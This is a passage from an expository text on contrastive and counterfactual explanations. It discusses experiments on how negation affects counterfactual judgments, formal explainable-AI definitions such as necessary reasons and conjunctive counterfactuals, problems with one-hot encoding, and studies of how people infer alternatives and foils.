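If the model labels an animal a fly and someone asks why it didn't choose "beetle", the answer is that the animal has five eyes rather than two. Its legs, wings and lack of a stinger are also grounds for calling it a fly, but a beetle shares them. If the foil is "bee", the number of eyes no longer distinguishes the two, and the answer is that the animal has no stinger and has two wings rather than four.

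Each answer gives a value for both the fact and the foil. "Because it doesn't have two eyes" would be true of the fly, but also of a spider. "Had it not had five eyes" wouldn't help either, because it doesn't specify how many eyes the animal would have instead. With two eyes and its other features unchanged, the animal would be a beetle, but with eight it would match no row of the table. The foil "beetle" determines which number is relevant, which the foil "not a fly" would not do.

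### Two switches and a light

Up to this point, "not" has had its ordinary logical meaning, on which a negated IF part is true in every world where the original statement is false. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion tested in 2018 whether people understand counterfactuals that way. Participants read about a light with two switches, A and B, and saw a picture of it. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position, both up or both down. In the picture both were up and the light was on. Participants judged a sentence as true, false or indeterminate. The researchers excluded the 38% who failed to reject a check sentence, which claimed that the light would be off if both switches were down. Romoli and colleagues reproduce the results:

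| Sentence | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off. | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down, the light would be off. | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off. | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off. | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on. | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

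"Switch A or switch B was down" and "switch A and switch B were not both up" are true in the same three cases: only A is down, only B is down, or both are down. Yet 69% accepted the sentence about the light being off when it used the first wording, and only 22% accepted it when it used the wording with "not".

This is a problem for the closest-world account whichever ranking one uses. Each of the closest worlds where the switches are not both up must be either one of the closest worlds where A is down or one of the closest worlds where B is down. Most participants agreed, when they judged the switches singly, that the light would be off in all of those worlds. If so, it must also be off in the closest worlds where the switches are not both up. Participants apparently also considered the arrangement with both switches down, which is a bigger change than necessary and leaves the light on. Ciardelli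 and colleagues concluded that theories of counterfactuals should give up the requirement of minimal change. In their own theory, we hold fixed only the facts that a supposition does not put at stake, and "not both up" puts the positions of both switches at stake.

In *The similarity approach strikes back*, Schulz defends the closest-world account by blaming the negation. On her proposal, "not both up" introduces three alternatives, one for each arrangement of the switches that makes it true. The counterfactual is true only if the light is off in the closest worlds for every alternative. The light is on when both switches are down, so the counterfactual is false. "A or B was down" introduces only two alternatives, A down and B down, and the light is off in the closest worlds for both.

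To support this, Schulz changed the scenario so that switch A was down, switch B was up and the electricity wasn't working. She asked 51 people whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches were already not both up, so a minimal change would restore the power, leave the switches alone and keep the light off. The theory of Ciardelli and colleagues also predicts that the light would stay off, because the supposition is consistent with the switches' actual positions. But 53% of the participants judged the sentence false and only 27% judged it true. After Schulz removed people who had failed check questions or finished within seconds, 59% judged it false. The word "not" seems to have led people to reconsider the switches' positions, even though the sentence didn't require them to change. The sample was small, and Schulz acknowledges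 that people may instead have wondered why the sentence mentioned the switches at all.

Romoli and colleagues found an effect of negation even without "both" or "or". Their participants saw twins, Arthur and Bill, trying to balance a see-saw on which each could sit on the left or the right. One group judged "If Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced", and another judged the same sentence with "not on the left". With only two sides, these describe the same change, but participants accepted the negated sentence much less often. The researchers also asked participants to choose from four pictures to show how things would look if the if-clause were true. Only 11% of those who read a sentence without negation included the picture with both boys on the right. About half included it after reading that one boy was not on the left, although the sentence didn't mention his brother,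 and about three quarters included it after reading "not both on the left".

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the counterfactual and kept the negation. The effect that remained was too small to account for the whole difference. The researchers keep minimal change and add that a negation brings in alternatives, which depend partly on the question under discussion. This matters for "not hot" because Schulz builds her alternatives only from the simple statements inside the negated one. "Not both up" contains two such statements, but "not hot" contains only one, so her rule wouldn't separate mild days from cold ones. If the alternatives depend on the question, they can be mild and cold when people are discussing the temperature, and something else when the question is whether to install air conditioning.

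The closest-world account also implies that if *A* would bring about *B*, *B* would bring about *A*, and *A* would bring about *C*, then *B* would bring about *C*. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested this rule on 80 people in three scenarios, and half of them violated it in at least one scenario. Hajek (2025) also objects to the account, partly because it handles unspecific IF parts badly, and wants to replace closeness with conditional chances. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, argues that the theory of Ciardelli and colleagues makes several wrong predictions, and looks to probabilities for a remedy.

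So the first step of the argument may need a better theory of truth than Lewis's. The other two steps don't depend on his theory in particular. Any theory of "had it not been hot" has to account for both mild days and cold days, whether it takes the nearest, weighs them by how likely they are or requires all of them to agree. The experiments also count against treating negation as the basic form of a counterfactual, since the sentences with "not" were the ones that divided participants.

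### Whether every alternative is a negation in disguise

A defender of negation can reply that a cold day is also a day that is not hot. On this view, imagining a cold day means first imagining the heat gone and then adding something, so the counterfactual still starts from a negation.

A contrary such as "cold" does entail "not hot", but the counterfactuals that start from them aren't equivalent, and neither follows from the other. In general, adding information to a counterfactual's "if" clause can change whether it is true. "If this match were struck, it would light" can be true while "if it were struck and it were wet, it would light" is false, because the closest worlds where someone strikes the match are dry ones. "Cold" adds information to "not hot" just as "struck and wet" adds information to "struck". If we measure closeness in steps along the temperature scale, then on the hot,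 sunny day the kiosk would still have been busy had it not been hot, but it would have been quiet had it been cold. Treating the second statement as a version of the first would make them seem contradictory, though they are consistent.

A compatible alternative, such as "sunny", doesn't even entail the negation, since a sunny day can be hot. The defender could correctly make the weaker claim that "sunny" denies the clouds on a cloudy day, since any false supposition conflicts with some fact. But the explanation was supposed to be about the heat, which "sunny" doesn't deny. "Had it been sunny" also isn't equivalent to "had it not been cloudy", because without the clouds it might have rained (the kiosk model treats rain as a separate value).

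In the see-saw experiment, "on the right" and "not on the left" are equivalent, so this is the most favourable case for treating the alternative as a reworded negation, but people still judged the two sentences differently.

### Whether a negation avoids an arbitrary choice

Another defence of negation is that it is neutral. A person who says "had it been cold" has picked cold over mild, perhaps for no good reason, while "had it not been hot" covers both.

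On the closest-world account, a counterfactual that starts from a negation still depends on a choice of alternative, but that choice is made in the ranking of worlds, which a reader of the explanation cannot see. In Hitchcock's drug trial, the choice is in the proportions of placebos and strong doses, which the phrase "not moderate" also leaves out.

It can be hard to find a standard replacement that works for every cause. Humphreys proposed comparing each cause with a neutral state, such as the placebo, which would avoid choosing a replacement case by case. Hitchcock answers with the example of a blood pressure of 180/120, which is dangerously high. If the neutral state is zero, a pressure of 180/120 promotes survival, because people with no blood pressure are dead. If it is the healthiest pressure, say 120/80, high pressure correctly reduces survival, but the healthy pressure becomes causally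 neutral because it is compared with itself. If it is the population's average, the effect of a given pressure on survival depends on how healthy everyone else is. A day's temperature poses the same problem, because there is no neutral weather to compare heat with.

A negation can be neutral if it covers all the alternatives at once, roughly as Schulz proposes for the switches. But such a negation often doesn't determine the prediction. On the hot, sunny day, neither "busy" nor "quiet" follows from "not hot". The results for the two switches have the same pattern, since about as few people accepted that the light would be off as accepted that it would be on. When all the alternatives lead to the same prediction, as on the hot, cloudy day, the neutral negation is true and covers more than any single named alternative. But someone first has to check the mild day and the cold day separately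 to know that their predictions are the same.

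## Explanations for features with more than two values

A negation names the alternative by itself only if the feature has two values, as when a model records every day as either hot or cold. A feature with *k* values can change in *k* − 1 ways. If several features have to change together, the number of ways is the product

$$(k_1 - 1)(k_2 - 1)\cdots(k_n - 1)$$

This number is always 1 for binary features, however many of them change. It is 6 when one feature with three values and another with four both change.

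When a feature has only two values, ruling out one identifies the other, so binary examples hide the difference between a negated counterfactual and a named alternative. Researchers often use such examples to introduce their definitions. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. The tree has four binary features, including whether the book is long or short. For a certain short book it predicts "reads", and the explanation of why it doesn't predict "skips" consists only of the book's length. Readers can infer that the tree would have predicted "skips" if the book had been long. If the tree also had a value for medium-length books, the same explanation would not specify which length would change the prediction.

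### Which features could change the prediction

This kind of explanation comes from formal explainable AI, where researchers translate a model into logic so that they can prove claims about its predictions rather than test them on samples. Let τ be the set of an input's feature values, and let M_π be the statement that the model predicts π. In the 2020 definition by Ignatiev and colleagues, a formal contrastive explanation is a minimal subset ρ of τ such that

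$$\tau \setminus \rho \not\models \mathcal{M}_\pi$$

In words, the values that remain after we remove ρ no longer guarantee the prediction. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, spell out the same condition for a classifier κ, an input *v* with class *c*, and a set of features *Y*:

$$\exists x.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \notin Y} (x_j = v_j)\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

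Every feature outside *Y* keeps its actual value, and at least one combination of values for the features in *Y* must lead to a different class. "Minimal" means that we can't drop any feature from *Y* without breaking this condition. Another explanation of the same prediction may still have fewer features.

The definition requires only that some change to the features' values would change the prediction. On the kiosk's hot, sunny day, {temperature} is a formal contrastive explanation because a cold day would have been quiet, even though a mild day would still have been busy. The explanation means only that some other temperature would have changed the prediction. This is weaker than "had it not been hot, the kiosk would have been quiet", but it is true however we measure distance.

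The counterpart of the formal contrastive explanation is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that each kind determines the other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the formal contrastive explanations, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of them, and every formal contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still uses these as the two main kinds, with the same definitions.

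A list of features without new values can be enough for some purposes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and their co-authors trained an ensemble of decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from imitations generated by a neural network. Each pixel had one of 16 shades. Many of the formal contrastive explanations consisted of a single pixel near the edge of the image. The researchers found that this was because the generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which real digits seldom have. The positions of the pixels were enough to expose this shortcut, but the explanations didn't specify which of a pixel's 15 other shades would change the label.

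### Six ways to change Susan's weight and blood type

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, try to supply the missing values. In their example, a classifier labels a patient called Susan, who is 55 or over, has blood type A and is overweight, as susceptible to a disease. This decision has two formal contrastive explanations, which they call necessary reasons: {age} and {weight, blood type}. The abductive explanations, or sufficient reasons, are {age, blood type} and {age, weight}. Each shares a feature with both necessary reasons, as the duality requires.

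The explanation {age} causes no difficulty, because the only alternative is to be under 55. The explanation {weight, blood type} is harder to use. Susan could be underweight or of normal weight, and her blood type could be B, AB or O, which makes six combinations. Ji and Darwiche also describe a variant of the classifier that gives Susan the same label and has exactly the same necessary and sufficient reasons for it. The table shows whether each classifier would still label her as susceptible:

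| Weight | Blood type | Original classifier | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | B | Yes | No |
| Underweight | AB | Yes | No |
| Underweight | O | No | Yes |
| Normal | B | Yes | Yes |
| Normal | AB | No | Yes |
| Normal | O | No | Yes |

Three of the six changes alter only the original classifier's decision, and two others alter only the variant's. The classifiers therefore disagree on five of the six alternatives, but someone who knew only that the decision depended on weight and blood type couldn't tell them apart.

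Ji and Darwiche's repair is easier to follow if we read {weight, blood type} as the property "Susan is overweight or has blood type A". Violating this property means making both parts false, which can be done in six ways. If we widen it to "she is overweight or has blood type A, B or AB", only two combinations violate it, underweight with type O and normal weight with type O, and both change the decision. Ji and Darwiche call the widened property a general necessary reason. The same decision has another, "she is underweight or overweight, or has blood type A or B", which only normal weight with type AB or O can violate. Together, the two properties identify all three combinations that change the original classifier's decision.

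The formal difference is small. Let *I* be the input, Δ the formula that is true of every input in the same class as *I*, σ the property, and *I* \ σ the part of the input that concerns features that don't appear in σ.

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad (I \setminus \sigma) \wedge \neg\sigma \not\models \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{general:}\quad (I \setminus \sigma) \wedge \neg\sigma \models \neg\Delta$$

If we violate an ordinary necessary reason and keep the rest of the input, the old decision is no longer guaranteed, whereas violating a general one guarantees a different decision.

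Susan would have to have none of the blood types in the set {A, B, AB}. The general necessary reason is therefore still negated ("had she been neither overweight nor of type A, B or AB"), but Ji and Darwiche add values to it until every remaining alternative gives the same result. The same method turns "had it not been hot" into "had it been neither hot nor mild", which is true on the kiosk's hot, sunny day and leaves only "cold". This keeps the form of a negation without its ambiguity, though someone still has to check the alternatives first.

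Sufficient reasons can be widened too. One of Susan's ordinary sufficient reasons is that she is 55 or over and has blood type A. The general version is that she is 55 or over and has blood type A or B. Both versions show that her weight is irrelevant given the other two facts, but the general one adds a semifactual, which is that the decision would have been the same even if her blood type had been B. For the variant classifier, the corresponding set of blood types is A or O.

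Ji and Darwiche don't count every widened property as a general reason. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of Lara, a patient whose case is the same except that diabetes replaces age. Anyone with diabetes who is under- or overweight and has blood type A, B or AB is also guaranteed to get the same decision. Darwiche excludes this condition because it involves three features when two are enough. With that restriction, we can recover every ordinary reason from a general one by keeping only the patient's own values. If all the features are binary, the general and ordinary reasons are the same, because there is nothing to widen.

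The gain is largest for numbers, which have many possible values. Another of Darwiche's examples is a decision tree that splits age at 18 and 40, and body mass index at 25, 27 and 30. It returns "yes" for a person aged 42 with an index of 28. The ordinary sufficient reason merely repeats the input, that the person is 40 or over with an index from 27 up to 30. Darwiche's general reason gives two broader justifications, being at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. The tree also shows why {age} alone would mislead as a formal contrastive explanation. With the same index, this person would have got a "no" at 16 but still a "yes" at 30.

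*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces conditions of the form "feature = value" with conditions that allow a set of values, in both abductive and formal contrastive explanations. It proves that the hitting-set relation between the two kinds of explanation still holds.

### All the closest alternatives, or one with a guarantee

In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues approach the problem from the closest-world account of counterfactuals. Their closest-world counterfactual explanation lists every input that has a different prediction and differs from the original in as few features as possible, and joins them with "or". Their example has three binary features:

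$$\kappa(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The input (1, 0, 0) is in class 0. Changing one feature at a time gives (0, 0, 0), which is also in class 0, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are in class 1. The explanation is therefore "had *x*₂ or *x*₃ been 1, the class would have been 1". For the kiosk's hot, sunny day, it would be "had it been cold or rainy". Both explanations list alternatives joined by "or" instead of negating the original condition.

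One drawback is that the explanation applies only to the closest inputs. For example, (0, 1, 0) also has *x*₂ = 1, but its class is 0. Another is that the list can become very long, or even infinite when features are continuous.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a second form, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which gives up the complete list in return for a broader guarantee. It has three parts. The set γ contains the features that change. The witness **y** is an actual input with a different prediction, and it supplies their new values. The support δ contains features that have to keep their old values from the original input **v**. All other features are free. The condition is that

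$$\forall x \in [\mathbf{y}]_\gamma \cap [\mathbf{v}]_\delta.\quad \kappa(x) \neq c$$

which means that every input with the witness's values on γ and the original values on δ has a class other than *c*. For the input (1, 0, 0) there are two such explanations:

- Change *x*₂ to 1 and keep *x*₁ at 1, and the class will be 1 whatever *x*₃ is.
- Change *x*₃ to 1, and the class will be 1 whatever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are.

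The possible sets γ are provably exactly the sets in formal contrastive explanations. The guarantee comes from specifying the new values and what has to stay the same, and it never requires changing more features.

This result also makes the explanations practical to compute. The algorithm starts with an input of a different class and allows all features to change. It goes through the features one by one, using a logical solver to check whether the class can still differ if that feature returns to its original value. If so, the feature stays at that value. This pass produces a minimal set of changes and a witness. A second pass goes through the unchanged features and releases each one that the new prediction doesn't depend on. The features it can't release form the support. The algorithm doesn't need a measure of distance in either pass.

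Ji and Darwiche's general necessary reason generalises by covering several replacement values while holding the rest of the input fixed. A conjunctive counterfactual instead fixes one replacement value for each changed feature and lets part of the rest vary. How much can vary depends on the replacement. If the kiosk's hot, cloudy day had been cold, the kiosk would have been quiet whatever the sky, but if it had been mild, the sky would have had to stay cloudy, because a mild, sunny day is busy.

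By default, the replacement is whatever witness the solver finds, and the person who asked the question doesn't choose it. Ignatiev and colleagues found that 35.1% of the default witnesses for their neural networks lay almost on the decision boundary, where a guarantee tends to need a large support. They offer an optional step that moves the witness further into the new class without changing any more features. This gives a better guarantee, but a patient or loan applicant might have preferred the value nearer to their own.

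### Any other class, or a particular one

The condition above requires only that the class differ from *c*, so the explanation is untargeted. In the targeted version, one chooses a class *q* in advance and replaces κ(*x*) ≠ *c* with κ(*x*) = *q*. The 2020 paper makes the same distinction for formal contrastive explanations. The basic version answers "why π and not not-π?", where the foil is the negation of the outcome, and the targeted version answers "why π and not δ?" for a named foil δ. The hitting-set duality holds only for the basic version.

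With three or more classes, an untargeted guarantee can be of little use. Darwiche gives the example of a lender that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. If an applicant who got a small loan asks what would change the decision, a correct untargeted answer might describe changes that would get the application declined. Darwiche solves this by merging "small loan" and "declined" into one class, so any change that takes the applicant out of that class must lead to the large loan.

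Naming a foil still doesn't determine a single answer. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define several versions of the question "why P but not Q?", whose answers state both the actual properties and their replacements. In one example, a classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is under a metre in size, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. The bird to be explained is large, with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The answer based on the smallest change is that it would have been a seagull if it had been small and had no pouch. The answer based on the shortest reasons for each label adds a grey wing, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". This bird wouldn't need a grey wing to count as a seagull, so the second answer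 is a poor guide to what would have to change.

### Results on trained models

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their explanations on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For each dataset they trained an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. They treated every input column as a number, so the experiments cover features with many values but not unordered categories such as blood type.

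They computed the full list of closest alternatives only for the tree ensembles, because the trees' thresholds divide each numerical feature into a finite number of intervals. The computation reached its five-minute limit for 428 predictions. For the other 3,327, the list had between 1 and 17,697 entries, with a median of 19. Few people would find an explanation with 19 alternatives joined by "or" useful, let alone one with thousands. They computed all the conjunctive explanations within the limit, in a median time of half a second.

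The researchers also compared the conjunctive explanations with three methods that each return a single input with a different prediction: the method of Wachter and colleagues, and two later programs called DiCE and Growing Spheres. The table gives the mean number of features that each method changed:

| Method | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 2.0 | 2.1 |
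| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 20.1 |

The conjunctive explanations changed a median of one feature, and they changed no more features than DiCE's counterfactuals in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading this as a general ranking. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises the total size of the changes, not their number, and the version tested here also aimed for a predicted probability of 1, which may have made the changes larger than necessary. DiCE was faster on the tree ensembles.

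The comparison also showed that some of DiCE's changes were superfluous. For each input that DiCE returned, the researchers computed an abductive explanation, a set of values that guarantees the new prediction. This set left out at least one of DiCE's changes in 22.6% of cases for the tree ensembles and 9.2% for the networks. The applicant could have skipped those changes and still got the new prediction. A conjunctive counterfactual has no superfluous changes because its set of changes is minimal.

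The guarantee covers much more for the tree ensembles than for the neural networks. For the tree ensembles, 58.3% of the features could take any value, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness. For the neural networks, 17.4% of the features could take any value, and 21.8% of the explanations covered only the witness. The optional improvement to the witness raised the first of these network figures to 22.2% and lowered the second to 11.8%. So an explanation for a network may well involve changing one feature and keeping most of the others exactly as they are.

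Even the figure for trees is somewhat inflated, because it includes features that the model ignores. On the "promoters" dataset, the tree ensemble used only one of the 58 features, so 98.3% were free, but none of these affected the prediction. Among the features that the models used, an average of 48.9% were free.

### When "hot" is a column of its own

It might seem that we could avoid all this by making every feature binary. Programmers often do split a category into yes/no columns, because many models accept only numbers. In this encoding, called one-hot, each category gets its own column, and the column for the actual category is 1 while the others are 0. (The "hot" in the name means "switched on" and has nothing to do with temperature.) The kiosk's temperature would become three columns:

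| | Hot? | Mild? | Cold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild day | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold day | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot day with "hot" switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we change only the first column to 0, which now seems to be the one alternative that "not hot" names, we get the last row, a day with no temperature at all. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, calls such inputs "nonsense states" because they match nothing in the original data. Turning on several columns at once produces another kind of nonsense state, such as a day that is both hot and cold.

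If distance is the number of changed columns, a search for the nearest counterfactual tends to return the row of zeros, even though it describes an impossible day. Switching "hot" off changes one column, while replacing "hot" with "mild" or "cold" changes two.

The model will still return a prediction for a day without a temperature. With the kiosk's original scores, a sunny day without a temperature gets 3 points, one short of the 4 it needs for "busy", so the model predicts "quiet". Suppose the programmer takes one point off each temperature score and lowers the threshold from 4 to 3. The predictions for all nine real days stay the same, but the sunny day without a temperature still gets 3 points, which is now enough for "busy". So if an explainer tests what would have happened "had it not been hot" by switching off a column, two models that agree about every possible day can give different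 answers, because the result depends on how someone happened to write down the scores.

The usual remedy is a constraint. If a category has *C* possible values, *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) requires that

$$x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_C = 1, \qquad x_1, \ldots, x_C \in \{0, 1\}$$

so that switching one column off forces another on. The search becomes a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some variables can take any value in a range and others only 0 or 1. Standard solvers can handle fairly large problems of this type.

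Russell needed a more elaborate version for linear classifiers on credit data. One of his features, the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment, can also take special codes, such as −7 for borrowers to whom the question doesn't apply and −9 for those without a credit record. These codes aren't quantities, so going from −7 to −8 isn't a small change the way going from seven months to eight is. Russell gave each code its own column, with one more for the number of months, and added constraints that allow either a number or a single code. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) reports a flaw in how his software handled features that consist only of categories. The software stored the first category as a continuous variable, which worked for the original linear models but produced fractional categories with some neural networks. Replacing that variable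 with a yes/no column fixed the problem.

Some software has not included such a constraint. According to *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), the public code for an earlier method called Actionable Recourse converted categorical columns to binary where it could and dropped the more complicated ones. To use that method in a comparison, the researchers corrected its output by keeping the category with the highest value. This produces a valid input, but a rounding rule then determines which alternative the explanation names.

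Formal methods have this problem too. Huang and colleagues point out that if features have been split into binary columns, the explainer needs information about which columns belong together and must reason about them as a group, or its results will be unsound. Without that information, the column "hot" could count as a complete formal contrastive explanation based on a day that can't exist. Darwiche avoids the split and works with many-valued features directly, which he considers critical both to what the explanations mean and to how fast they can be computed.

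Once the columns form a group, an explainer can correctly express both a negation and a named alternative. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) explains predictions with rules. For a categorical feature, a rule can require one value, as in "mild", or exclude up to *C* − 1 of its *C* values, as in "not hot". It can't require two values or combine a requirement with exclusions, because requiring one value already excludes the others. Excluding *C* − 1 values has the same effect as requiring the one that remains.

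The constraint ensures that another value replaces "hot", and the distance function determines which one. In Russell's method, switching to a new category adds more distance if its column varies little in the data, so a rare category is farther away than a fairly common one. If mild days greatly outnumber cold ones, and either would change the prediction, the first search will favour "mild". His program states that a feature took one value "rather than" another. It then forbids the category it has just used, while still allowing other values of the same feature, and searches again. For the kiosk's hot, cloudy day, successive searches could return "mild rather than hot" and "cold rather than hot" as separate explanations.

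## Which alternative people have in mind, and whether naming it helps

A distance function can rank "mild" ahead of "cold", or the reverse. People who hear "had it not been hot" fill in the alternative themselves, and the explanation can mislead them if theirs differs from the program's. Van Fraassen left this choice to context. Experiments on negated sentences and why-questions indicate more specifically which alternatives people choose, and user studies have tested whether it helps to name the alternative for them.

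### How people fill in a negation

Someone who hears "this is not a dog" in conversation would expect a wolf, or at least another animal, even though the sentence is logically just as true of a screwdriver. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) call this conversational negation, in which a speaker who denies one description often suggests that a similar one applies. To measure which alternatives people accept, they combined 50 nouns with related and unrelated words into 2,649 pairs. They put each pair into two sentences, one that corrects a mistake ("This is not an X, it is a Y") and one that offers something in place of what is missing ("There is no X here, but there is a Y"). At least ten people rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for whether someone could reasonably say it in ordinary life.

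The researchers set aside the pairs on which raters disagreed too much, which was more than half of them. They kept 1,231 pairs for "This is not" and 1,203 for "There is no". These are the median ratings for six of the eight relations they tested:

| Relation between the words | "This is not …" | "There is no …" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (broccoli, firm) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Broader category (trumpet, instrument) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
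| Free associate (giraffe, trees) | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Similar appearance (dress, trousers) | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Same dictionary category (bag, bread bin) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Used in similar contexts (trumpet, saxophone) | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Raters rejected unrelated words in both sentences and accepted words with similar uses in both. Ratings differed most between the two sentences for free associates, the words that come to mind when people hear the noun. For example, "This is not a castle, it is a prince" is odd because nobody would mistake a prince for a castle, but "There is no castle here, but there is a prince" is reasonable because castles and princes belong to the same situations.

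The medians probably exaggerate the effect of the wording. The two columns come from partly different pairs, and excluding disputed pairs pushed the remaining ratings towards the extremes. Where both sentences had reliable ratings, raters ranked the alternatives in nearly the same order. The wording seems to affect how far an alternative can differ from the original more than which alternatives people like best.

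"Sunny" is probably an associate of "hot", like the prince and the castle. The two often occur together, but sunshine is not a temperature that someone could mistake for heat. If adjectives behave like the nouns in this study, people won't readily accept "sunny" as a correction of "hot", but they will accept it as a consolation, as in "it wasn't hot, but at least it was sunny". The consolation describes a sunny day without heat, which favours the readings of "sunny rather than hot" that remove the heat.

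The psychologists Oaksford and Stenning, whose work Kruszewski and colleagues draw on, described in 1992 how people narrow down a contrast class. In their example, "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train", stress on "train" suggests another vehicle, while stress on "Manchester" suggests another city. People use general knowledge of travel to identify the types of alternative (travellers, destinations and vehicles) and knowledge of the particular case to rule some out. If Johnny set off from London, he is unlikely to have gone by ship. Oaksford and Stenning concluded that the alternatives should be as similar as possible to the negated part "in the relevant respects". For someone choosing what to wear, the relevant respect of a hot day is its temperature, so the alternatives are mild and cold. For someone choosing between the beach and a museum, it may be whether the weather suits the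 beach, so "sunny" could qualify too.

Some psychologists hold that a negation brings alternatives to mind immediately, while others hold that people first take in only the denial and look for alternatives later, if they need to. Both sides accept that the alternatives affect how people eventually interpret the sentence.

Kruszewski and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from the words alone. They represented each noun as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers that a program computes from the words that share sentences with it in a text collection of 2.8 billion words. Their measure of similarity between two nouns is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

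$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

On pairs held back for testing, this similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings for "This is not" and 0.89 with those for "There is no", where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers rated the same pairs themselves, their ratings correlated only slightly better, at 0.89 and 0.93. A model that also used the rest of the sentence and was trained on some of the ratings did about one percentage point better than similarity alone.

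The largest errors often involved pairs of words that share a topic but aren't good alternatives to each other, such as "lizard" and "tongue". Synonyms would also cause problems, but the data contained few of them. The vectors for "automobile" and "car" should be very similar, although "This is not an automobile, it is a car" makes little sense.

Opposites have very similar word vectors because people use them in the same contexts. A program that looks for the word most similar to "hot" may therefore choose "cold", even though the two are at opposite ends of the temperature scale. One that looks for the nearest temperature will choose "mild".

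Similarity can score an alternative that someone proposes, but it doesn't give "not an apple" a meaning of its own. Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh (2021), in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, attempted this by combining logical negation with general knowledge. Suppose the only words are "apple", "orange", "fig" and "movie". Logically, "not apple" covers the other three equally. People usually think of an apple as a fruit, and in this example "fruit" is a mixture of the three fruits:

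$$\text{fruit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{apple} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{orange} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\text{fig}$$

Combining "not apple" with "fruit" keeps only what they share:

$$\text{not apple, among fruit} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{orange} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\text{fig}$$

The movie is no longer a candidate, and the orange remains twice as likely as the fig. For real words, the researchers took the categories from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and gave nearer categories more weight. They tested the method on the ratings that Kruszewski and colleagues had collected. Logical negation alone correlated negatively with the ratings, because it favours the words least like the original. With the categories added, the best version reached a correlation of 0.635. Plain similarity scored much higher, but this method constructs a meaning for the negated word.

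Rodatz and colleagues note that their method doesn't handle negations that suggest an opposite. "Alice is not happy" suggests that she is sad, not that she is cheerful, although "cheerful" occurs in similar contexts to "happy". "Not hot" may likewise suggest "cold", as the tendency to strengthen contradictories into contraries would predict. The noun ratings can't test this, since nouns like "trumpet" have no opposites.

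### Inferring an unstated foil

Why-questions also leave an alternative unstated, but this alternative, called the foil, is an outcome rather than a condition. Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was, but he had a different foil in mind from the journalist's. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses his case to introduce an experiment on how people infer the foil. The experiment had 15 vignettes, with three versions of each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why.

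The researchers divided 200 participants into four groups of about 50. Everyone read the same vignettes and chose one of three alternatives each time, but each group answered a different question:

- **Foil:** What did the person asking "why" mean?
- **Prior expectation:** What could happen next? (This group didn't learn what had happened.)
- **Closeness:** Which alternative is closest to what happened?
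- **Hindsight expectation:** What could have happened instead?

They then compared how often each group chose each alternative. Foil choices correlated most strongly with hindsight expectation (0.82), which alone accounted for about 67% of the variation in those choices. The correlations were 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation, which alone accounted for about 37% and 33%. In a model with all three, closeness had no reliable effect of its own.

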